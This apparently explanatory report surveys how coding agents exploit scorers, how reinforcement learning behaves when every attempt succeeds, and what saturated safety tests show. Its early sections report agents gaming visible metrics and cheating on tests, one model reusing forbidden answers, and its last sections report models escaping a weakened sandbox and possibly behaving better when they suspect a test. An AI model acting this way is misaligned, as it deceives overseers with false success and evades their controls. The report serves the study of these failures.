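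In the 43 Kernel-Bench tasks, the agent had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and the speed metric had no fixed maximum. The agent saw how fast its program ran in isolation, while the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model with it. In the ten ALE-Bench tasks, which included scheduling and packing problems, the agent saw results on some of the test cases, and the hidden measure used all of them.

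The measured score improved without any real improvement in 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench attempts and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench attempts. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between the share of tasks with a measured gain and the share with a real gain grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and that later steps increasingly favour programs that exploit the measure.

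Some of these gains may be real but useless. If a program accounts for 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1% of the total, which can easily be smaller than the variation between runs. The study counts such a speedup as reward hacking, although the agent improved exactly what the visible measure tracks.

A longer search can also find more flaws, and so widen the gap, without agents becoming more willing to exploit the scorer. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that drawing more samples can expose rarer errors in a scorer. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of producing a program that the scorer overrates, and the search keeps any such program. The chance of having found one is 26% after ten steps, which matches the study's first figure, and 95% after 100 steps, far above the study's 57.8 points. The comparison is rough, because tasks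 differ and real gains can close the gap again.

The selection rule alone can lead to an exploit. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search later chose a different program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The genuine compiler still had plenty of room to improve, so a lack of headroom can't explain this exploit.

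An agent that has exploited the scorer once may also keep doing it. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a memory of earlier games. The first use of a shortcut often came after several games, and a model that had used one almost always did so again. The repetition may partly be because some runs were prone to exploitation from the start, but it also fits models' tendency to continue their own recent patterns.

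### Instructions against exploitation

Clear instructions can prevent much exploitation. In the AgentPressureBench experiment with four agents and three tasks, all 12 runs with the default instructions exploited the scorer. A reminder to treat the public test as held-out data reduced this to 9 of 12. An explicit ban on using the test's answers to build or tune the program reduced it to 1 of 12 (8.3%). With so few runs, the true rate under the ban could be anywhere from almost zero to about 38%.

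Two agents' reasoning helps explain the difference. Under the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed the shortcut, then reread the instructions and rejected it. Its final hidden score was 0.97, the same as in the run where it had exploited the public test. With the milder reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided that one use of the answers was not allowed, then used them in another way and finished with a public score of 1.00 and a hidden score of 0.01.

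Wording had an equally large effect on Zhong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests. With loose instructions, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. With the strictest instructions, which were to stop if the tests were wrong and explain why, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. Stricter wording made much less difference on the SWE-bench tasks, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

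When agents could end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3, but it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for all the models, but it also hurt their performance on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss, though some cheating remained.

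These results suggest that agents often exploit a scorer because nobody has clearly ruled it out. This explains only part of the behaviour, since Roth and colleagues still found some exploitation when they explicitly banned it. Developers also have to foresee a shortcut before they can specifically ban it.

Asking agents to check themselves has given less consistent results. In the Kernel-Bench study, a model reviewed its progress for signs of exploitation after a set share of steps. The exploitation rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5% with reviews after 15% of steps, but stayed around 80% at 10% and 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work, so the improvement may be chance. On ALE-Bench, a review after each improvement in the score coincided with a rise in the exploitation rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

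### Separating headroom from the other causes

None of these experiments varied headroom alone. Harder games and longer tasks make a good score less likely, but they don't change how far the agent can improve. *ImpossibleBench* removes all room for honest improvement, but it also gives the agent contradictory requirements.

Zhao and colleagues came closer in *SpecBench* by adding harder visible tests, which created new headroom. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. The new tests also gave the agents more information about what the hidden tests required, so even a consistent result could have come from either the headroom or the added information.

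The agents in AgentPressureBench all started with a weak program that left plenty of room for improvement. A better-controlled experiment would give some agents a program already close to the maximum attainable score, while keeping the shortcut, the messages and the number of rounds the same. If agents exploit the scorer because they have run out of legitimate ways to improve, those with the better program should do it sooner. A third group could start with a perfect public score and no rule that ends the run. These agents would gain nothing from exploiting the scorer, so they should rarely do it.

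The existing runs could also provide some evidence, because the software recorded a public and a hidden score after each round. Researchers could check whether agents tend to start exploiting the scorer after the hidden score has stopped improving. GPT-5.4's first-round exploits in the pilot don't fit that pattern, but Claude Opus 4.6 often made several honest attempts first. Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt about the cause, because requests for a better score accumulate over the same rounds.

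## What happens in reinforcement learning when every attempt succeeds?

Reinforcement learning uses a model's scores to adjust its weights, the numbers that training sets. When every attempt at a task succeeds, the most common training methods teach the model nothing from that task, because they reward an attempt for being better than the model's other attempts, and none is. This happens on more tasks as the model improves, so developers filter out the solved tasks, choose harder ones or find ways to make the solved ones hard again.

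### Why equal scores give no signal

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the score (or reward) is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has the model attempt each task G times, often 8 or 16. It then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

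A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If four of eight attempts succeed, the successes get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. The same happens when all eight fail.

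Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance that a group carries any signal is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Groups with a signal, 8 attempts | Groups with a signal, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% |
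| 98% | 15% | 28% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% |

When a model succeeds on 98% of its attempts, all eight attempts succeed in 85% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no training signal. Doubling the number of attempts per group nearly doubles the chance of a signal but also doubles the compute each group requires.

Groups that do contain a failure also provide a limited training signal. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) derives that, when groups are large, the average weight GRPO gives a task with success rate p is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the reward. This weight falls from 0.5 at a success rate of 50% to 0.14 at 98%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that small groups penalise wrong answers to easy tasks too little. For example, if a model with a 98% success rate fails once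 in eight attempts, the group mean is only 87.5%. Before division by the standard deviation, the failure therefore counts as 0.875 below average instead of 0.98.

Training can still change a model when every attempt gets the same reward, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had got either always right or always wrong in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated what was left of the updates.

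### Filtering out uniform groups

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the share of tasks with only correct attempts kept rising during training, so each update relied on fewer tasks and became noisier. Their remedy, dynamic sampling, discards a task's group of attempts if they are all right or all wrong, and generates new groups until the batch is full.

The researchers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Dynamic sampling raised its score from 42% to 50%. They had already added several other changes, and the gain might have been different without them. Eight percentage points is also only two or three problems, although the researchers averaged 32 attempts at each.

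Dynamic sampling uses compute on groups that it then discards. By the formula, a task with a 98% success rate needs about seven groups of eight attempts to produce one useful group, and a task at 99% needs about 13. Yu and colleagues report that the extra sampling hardly affected their total training time, because a few very long answers determine how long each step takes, and the model needed fewer steps.

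Dynamic sampling does worse when every generated token counts toward the budget. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on small models with equal token budgets. Dynamic sampling finished 1.8 points behind ordinary GRPO, because the discarded groups used up part of its budget. The two results come from different models and different measures of efficiency, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that dynamic sampling suits developers who are short of time better than those who are short of compute.

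Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that, among the groups the filter keeps from a hard task, the average penalty for a wrong answer rises more than the average reward for a right one. With a 10% success rate and eight attempts, the penalty is 1.92 times as large as without filtering, while the reward hardly changes. They conclude that the model learns to avoid its mistakes but makes too little use of its rare successes.

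This argument is doubtful, because the filter removes only attempts with an advantage of zero. The remaining attempts keep their advantages, so the update's overall balance between rewards and penalties stays the same and only the averages change. Gan and colleagues did find that doubling the advantages of correct answers to hard tasks beat the best rival method by about five points, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, so favouring rare successes may help for some other reason. However, Gan and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which favours lucky scores.

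A filter can use less compute by removing solved tasks permanently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a training recipe that tracks each task's success rate and removes any task that reaches 90%. This raised the reward that training was approaching, but developers can't tell from the training rewards whether the model later forgets how to do a removed task.

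### Choosing tasks near 50%

Developers can avoid generating useless groups if they predict which tasks the model will solve about half the time. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simple predictor that reads the model's internal state after it has processed a task. At each step, the predictor estimated success rates for 24 candidate tasks, and the model trained on the six closest to 50%, plus two random ones.

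With equal token budgets, this selection raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another. Both gains held up in repeated runs and on new problems. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same set of tasks.

The gains appeared where the model failed most of the candidate tasks, so that choosing tasks near a 50% success rate meant choosing easier ones. This rule correctly predicted the outcome of five of six further tests that the researchers had registered in advance. More groups with a signal don't guarantee more learning, however. Where the model already solved most of the candidates, the method chose harder tasks and increased the share of groups with a signal by 8 to 19 percentage points in all seven settings, but it brought no significant gain in any of them.

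These results provide little evidence about severe saturation, because the easiest set of tasks had an average predicted success rate of 79%. A task that the model solves 79% of the time still gives a signal in about 85% of groups of eight attempts, so there was less to fix than there would be at a 98% success rate.

Even where selection helped, most of its advantage was temporary. When Singh and colleagues trained one model for twice as long, selection's lead over ordinary GRPO shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5. Doubling the learning rate (the size of each training step) gave ordinary GRPO about the same gain on that model as selection did.

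Success rates are also hard to track because the model changes at every step. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a method that picks tasks by their past success rates, then checks them again before training. Most of the tasks that failed the second check had become too easy. Small samples make tracking even harder. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) warns that a model may be able to solve a task even if it never succeeded at it in training. A task can also look solved by chance, since a model with a true success rate of 69% will succeed in all of its first eight attempts about 5% of the time.

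Selection can matter more when answers aren't simply graded right or wrong. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained a model on open-ended requests, grading the answers against lists of criteria, and kept only the requests that the starting model passed 20% to 50% of the time. Without this filter, the model scored 6.8 points lower on the hard requests in the ArenaHard benchmark. The exact limits mattered much less. The filter removed very hard requests as well as very easy ones, so the result doesn't show how much harm the easy ones did.

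### Starting from a failed attempt

A model that solves a task 97% of the time could still learn from its failures, but they rarely come up in ordinary training. Kim and colleagues make use of them with a method they call failure-prefix conditioning. They cut a failed answer off partway through and have the model continue from there. This makes the task hard again, because the model has to notice a mistake and recover from it.

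The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose answers were already correct 82.6% of the time on a training set of about 7,500 mathematics questions. They sampled 128 answers to each question and selected the 2,147 questions with 121 to 127 correct answers. For each one, they took a failed answer and tried cutting it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. They kept the partial answer from which the model still reached the right answer about half the time, and then trained the model with a variant of GRPO.

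| Training data | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6% |
| The whole training set | 40.9% |
| The 2,147 nearly solved questions | 40.7% |
| The same questions, continued from failed answers | 44.5% |
| 2,147 new questions of medium difficulty | 44.0% |

The third row shows how weak the ordinary signal is. The formula suggests that, with 16 attempts per question, 12% to 59% of the groups on these questions contained a failure at the start of training, yet accuracy barely changed. Continuing from failed answers worked about as well as finding new questions. Its half-point lead means little, because training on the new questions reached 44.4% when the researchers allowed longer answers.

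The improvement seems to come partly from better recovery from early mistakes. On a set of test questions, the researchers gave each model the first 30% of one of its own wrong answers. The original model's accuracy fell by 12 points, and the newly trained model's by 6.5. But the new model benefited less from a correct start, gaining 12.1 points where the original gained 20. Training apparently made it rely less on its earlier reasoning, even when that reasoning was right.

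Training on the same prefixes eventually stopped improving the average, but a second round with fresh failures raised it by half a point, to 45.0%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the comparison uses the best checkpoints from each round.

Finding the failures takes a lot of computation. The full procedure generated 5.3 billion tokens before training began, although Kim and colleagues describe shortcuts that reduce this to about 0.75 billion. The comparison with new questions doesn't count this computation or the work of collecting the questions. The method also can't use the 2,455 questions that the model answered correctly all 128 times. Adding the harder questions from the original set reduced the average to 42.3%, for reasons that aren't clear. All of these results come from one small model and one subject, and the developers with the most saturated tasks train much larger models.

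### Tasks that the model sets itself

Another approach is to train a model to produce its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model acts as both proposer and solver. It earns a reward for each task it proposes, based on how much the solver is expected to learn from it, and another for solving the task correctly. According to *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the tasks involve computer code, and an environment checks each one and establishes the correct answer before the solver attempts it.

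Rewarding the proposer for difficulty alone would fail, because it would favour impossible tasks, which teach the solver nothing. A reward for learnability should discourage both trivial and impossible tasks, and adjust as the solver improves. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies this idea to agents that search for information. As the solver improves, simple questions bring the proposer less reward, which pushes it towards harder ones.

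A success rate of 50% is an imperfect sign that a task is worth learning. If the proposer asks for the result of a coin toss, the solver will be right half the time however long it trains. Nearly every group will produce a training signal, but there will be nothing to learn. Ambiguous questions and unreliable answer keys have a similar effect. With code, the environment can catch some of these tasks by running the program twice. Newer work has started to cover tasks without a single right answer, which are harder to check. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A judge that accepts weak answers could make tasks look solved when they aren't.

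### How this differs from an agent that changes its own test

Arcadia's agents moved to harder tests because they detected that their metric was saturated, while their weights stayed the same. In reinforcement learning, the training software counts the successes and changes the task, so the model doesn't need to detect that the task has become easy. Training on the changed task then updates the model's weights.

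Telling an agent to improve its score can push it towards loopholes. In training, a group of attempts that all earn the same reward doesn't push the model towards loopholes or anything else. But the model keeps what it learned from earlier rewards, including any habit of looking for loopholes.

Training on self-generated tasks is closer to what Arcadia's agents did, because the model itself writes the harder tasks. But the model can shift towards harder tasks just because training has rewarded them, without identifying the old ones as too easy.

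### Pressures that remain when the main reward is flat

Developers often add smaller rewards or penalties to the main reward, for example to discourage long answers. When every answer is correct, these additions alone can determine which answers are reinforced. *APR* (2026) shows why, using a penalty on redundant text. If every answer is correct, each reward is 1 − βL, where L is the length and β sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting the mean removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation removes β.

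Suppose the model gives eight correct answers, four with 900 tokens and four with 1,100, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. The rewards are 0.991 and 0.989. GRPO gives the shorter answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1, as if the longer answers had been wrong. Making the penalty 100 times stronger would not change these advantages. A small reward for style would have the same effect.

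This can also affect groups that are almost uniform. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, some longer correct ones may get a negative advantage. This happens when an answer's length penalty exceeds the group's average by more than about 0.06. Dynamic sampling prevents the problem in fully correct groups if it filters by correctness rather than total reward. Another option is to penalise only extremely long answers. Yu and colleagues penalised only answers above 16,384 tokens, which leaves rewards equal within most groups of short correct answers.

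The arithmetic is certain, but it doesn't show how much a model's behaviour changes in practice. Experiments have mostly tested related situations. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output made training unstable on hard tasks, where every attempt fails in many groups. Applying these terms only to groups with mixed results reduced the instability but didn't end it, and removing them worked best.

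A model's behaviour can also drift in ways that don't affect its reward. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, models were instructed to put the final answer in a box, but the default scorer also accepted answers without one. The models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter scorer prevented this without lowering accuracy. The main reward still had room to rise in these runs, so the drift didn't depend on saturation.

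Rare exploits are most dangerous on hard tasks, because a single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* describes a small model trained on one hard geometry problem. The scorer rewarded an attempt that gave the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. After 58 steps, the model's average answer length had fallen from 511 tokens to 46, and its MATH-500 score from 65.0% to 48.4%.

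If honest and exploitative attempts all get full marks, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so it neither reinforces nor discourages the exploit. Repairing the scorer would make the exploitative attempts fail and restore the training signal, unless the developer has already removed the task as solved.

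## What can a safety test show once models pass it?

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of these tests are useful only while models fail them, because a failure suggests the model lacks the ability, while a pass may only mean that the test was too easy to show whether the model has it. By 2026 the leading models were passing many of these tests. Developers then had to rely on human trials, expert judgement or comparisons with earlier models, or add safeguards without knowing whether they were necessary.

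### Ruling a capability out

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities are what its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls rule-out evaluations. A low score shows that the model lacks a capability, while a high score means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. Similarly, a pilot who can't keep a plane level can't land it in a storm, but one who can keep it level may still be unable to land it. Rule-in evaluations are harder, and reliable success on one is evidence that the model has the capability.

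Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could guide someone through making a dangerous virus. A model with that ability would pass an easier planning test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 80% of the time. A failure lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to about 6%, but a pass raises it only to 23%.

Failing a test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the tester didn't elicit the model's best performance. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up a piece of low-level code. Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up takes an expert about 40 hours, so a tester who used only the standard scaffold would have placed the model below that level.

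A rule-out test can also stop being useful long before scores reach the maximum. On a set of small research projects, a model had to score below 0.6 for Anthropic to rule out that it had reached the next threshold for AI research. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, so the test could no longer rule this out, though it could still have ranked models.

### What replaced the tests for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model requires to its dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, the company decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached the next thresholds for biology or AI research, although the model had largely saturated the automated tests for both.

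In biology, Anthropic relied mainly on expert reviewers and on trials in which people worked with the model. In one trial, experts with PhDs wrote instructions for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. An average below 1.8 would have meant that Anthropic could no longer rule out the capability. The group with Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, compared with 5.6 in four days for Opus 4.5 and 8.4 in two days for Opus 4. Groups with more time had fewer failures, so the averages are weak evidence of which model helps most. The trial still supports Anthropic's decision, because 6.6 is far above 1.8.

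Anthropic based its decision on AI research mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five and found that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of 16.

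Such a follow-up can only lower the count, and Anthropic describes no similar check on the other eleven. Anthropic's conclusion may still be right, because the company also found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that an entry-level researcher could easily have done. These failures are ordinary evidence for ruling out a capability, except that they come from real work instead of a fixed test.

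The policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, within 30 attempts. That standard is generous, because a model that solves a task one time in ten has a 96% chance of solving it within 30 attempts. On another benchmark, CyberGym, Opus 4.6 scored 66% with one attempt per task. Anthropic considered all its cyber tests saturated, partly because its staff had seen abilities that the tests didn't capture.

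In his blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the model's release but argued that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for later models.

### Comparing each model with the last

In its later documents, Anthropic often judges a new model by comparing it with an earlier one. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and that the risks therefore remained low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison. Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical and biological risks than Mythos 5.

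Such a comparison is only as good as the judgement about the earlier model, and it fails if the tests are saturated for both.

Small improvements can also add up to cross a threshold even if none of them looks important. If each new model is 5% more capable than the last, the tenth will be 63% more capable than the starting point. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling" effect in one of its biology tests in the card for Opus 4.6, and so did not treat the test as strong evidence.

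Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by having teams of experts work with it on difficult scientific problems. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

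Models clearly have room to improve on this exercise, but thezvi objects that nobody knows which result would have changed the decision. This is a weakness because a test without a threshold can show that models are improving, but not whether they are still safe enough. The virus trial for Opus 4.6 had a numerical threshold, so outsiders could see how far the result was from it.

Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the weapons threshold once covered significant help to people seeking such weapons, but now requires the model to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. He considers this a weaker policy, because a model has to be more capable to cross the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but when a developer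 changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change improves the policy or weakens it.

### Measuring the pace of research

Once models had saturated its AI research tests, Anthropic put more weight on how much AI was speeding up its own work. One of its thresholds is AI doubling the pace of progress. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic's internal measures didn't show a sustained acceleration of that size.

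By November the evidence was much closer to the threshold. In the card for Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic estimated 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic fitted the data 100 times in slightly different ways, and 32 of the fits gave at least twice the earlier pace. The best estimate was below the threshold, but the data didn't rule out the possibility that Anthropic had crossed it.

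METR estimated the acceleration independently after an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's figure as 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most, but not necessarily all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra speed in Anthropic's estimate, for example, AI alone would bring the pace to 1.7 times the earlier one.

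METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the models appeared to have crossed it.

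Anthropic soon accepted that it had met the threshold, though on different grounds. Its policy applies when the company either observes or expects the acceleration. In an investor filing that thezvi quotes, the company based its decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but outsiders can't rerun a company's measurements of its own staff the way they could, in principle,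 rerun a public benchmark.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also depends on tasks that models fail. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and has the model attempt it. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

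In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula that METR (2026) gives for the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 3 hours.

When the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than h, the results determine h fairly well. Otherwise the estimate depends heavily on β, the slope of the curve. Suppose a model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. Its horizon is 20 hours if β is 1.5, 32 hours if β is 1 and 58 hours if β is 0.7. Results on shorter tasks help somewhat in estimating β, but they can't show whether the slope stays the same beyond eight hours.

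If a model passes all the longest tasks, testers can't set a clear upper limit on its horizon. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 160 hours has a 62% chance of passing five 16-hour tasks in a row, and one with a horizon of 1,600 hours has a 95% chance. Five passes are therefore weak evidence about which of these horizons a model has.

METR shows this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each one. Any given task is missing from more than a third of these samples. If only one or two failures hold the estimate down, the samples without them give much longer horizons.

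This happened with Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The fitting method also affects the estimates. In March 2026, METR found that it had been using the wrong version of the regression, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

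For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours. Just 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current suite. A minimum can show that a model has reached some level of ability, but it can't rule out that the model has reached a more dangerous one. METR also described its June estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

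More long tasks would help, but METR (2026) expanded its suite in January, and its February progress report described even the larger version as nearly saturated. Lee calculates that METR would have to pay at least $8,000 to time one person on a single 160-hour task, and many experienced programmers couldn't take that much time away from their jobs. Longer tasks also tend to involve other people and changing goals, which makes them harder to turn into self-contained tests with clear scores.

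Developers have longer tests of their own. When METR assessed Mythos 5.2, it cited an internal Anthropic benchmark of research tasks that each represent about a month of academic work. thezvi reports that the model solved a clear majority of them and nearly saturated another long task, of which earlier models had solved half to three quarters.

### Cyber ranges that models complete

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking skills on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. It previously adapted public hacking puzzles, but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

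AISI built a range called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

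The increase from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself, since chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time. Completing the second range is stronger evidence. The institute concludes that its estimates of leading models' abilities can change noticeably with a new version of an existing model. An assessment made before release may therefore go out of date even if the model keeps its name.

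Passing one of these ranges supports a stronger conclusion than passing a rule-out test, because the model has carried out an attack from start to finish. But AISI points out that the networks are small and undefended, and that the model begins with access to them. The result doesn't show what the model would do against a company that detects intruders and responds.

Models can also still score higher on the ranges, and the number of completed steps still shows differences between models that don't finish. Once a model finishes every time, the institute will need defended or larger networks to learn more.

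### Misbehaviour scores near zero

Tests of misbehaviour have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Anthropic put its models into more than 1,800 situations in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox.

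| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The difference between the last two models could be chance, because its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. Even a model with no violations in 1,800 scenarios could have a true violation rate of almost 0.17%, or about 1,700 violations in a million similar situations.

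That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, is the same model with stricter safeguards. Both expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model would still break out 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, but never when it recognised one. If it recognised the test in 92% of scenarios, its score would be 3.1%. The whole improvement could then come from the model recognising tests more often. There is no evidence that recognition was this common or had this effect, but the score alone can't rule it out.

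Suspecting a test could also make a model behave worse. A model that recognises an artificial puzzle with only one solution may decide that the tester wants it to escape. Researchers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test and what it does when it doesn't. Anthropic tried to suppress Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested and then repeated its behavioural tests. Records of real use also provide evidence, though rare misbehaviour is easy to miss in them.

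A model can misbehave less often than its predecessors and still pose a greater risk. According to an unofficial guide by hugobowne, in *Overview*, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, down from 25% two generations earlier, yet it posed a greater alignment-related risk than any previous Anthropic model. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people may give it more access.

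Real incidents can also change an assessment based on good scores. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Acting as if a threshold has been crossed

A developer that can't rule out a capability can add safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't reached its next AI research threshold, but still prepared the report on the model's risk of sabotage that its policy would require above that threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". It confirmed that classification in September, in *Path to Astra*.

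Safeguards are justified when the probability of a dangerous capability, multiplied by the harm it could cause without them, exceeds their cost. If the harm is ten times the cost, the developer should use safeguards whenever the probability is above 10%. In the virus example, a failed test lowered the probability to 6%, so the developer could go without safeguards, but a passed test left it at 23%, so the developer would need them.

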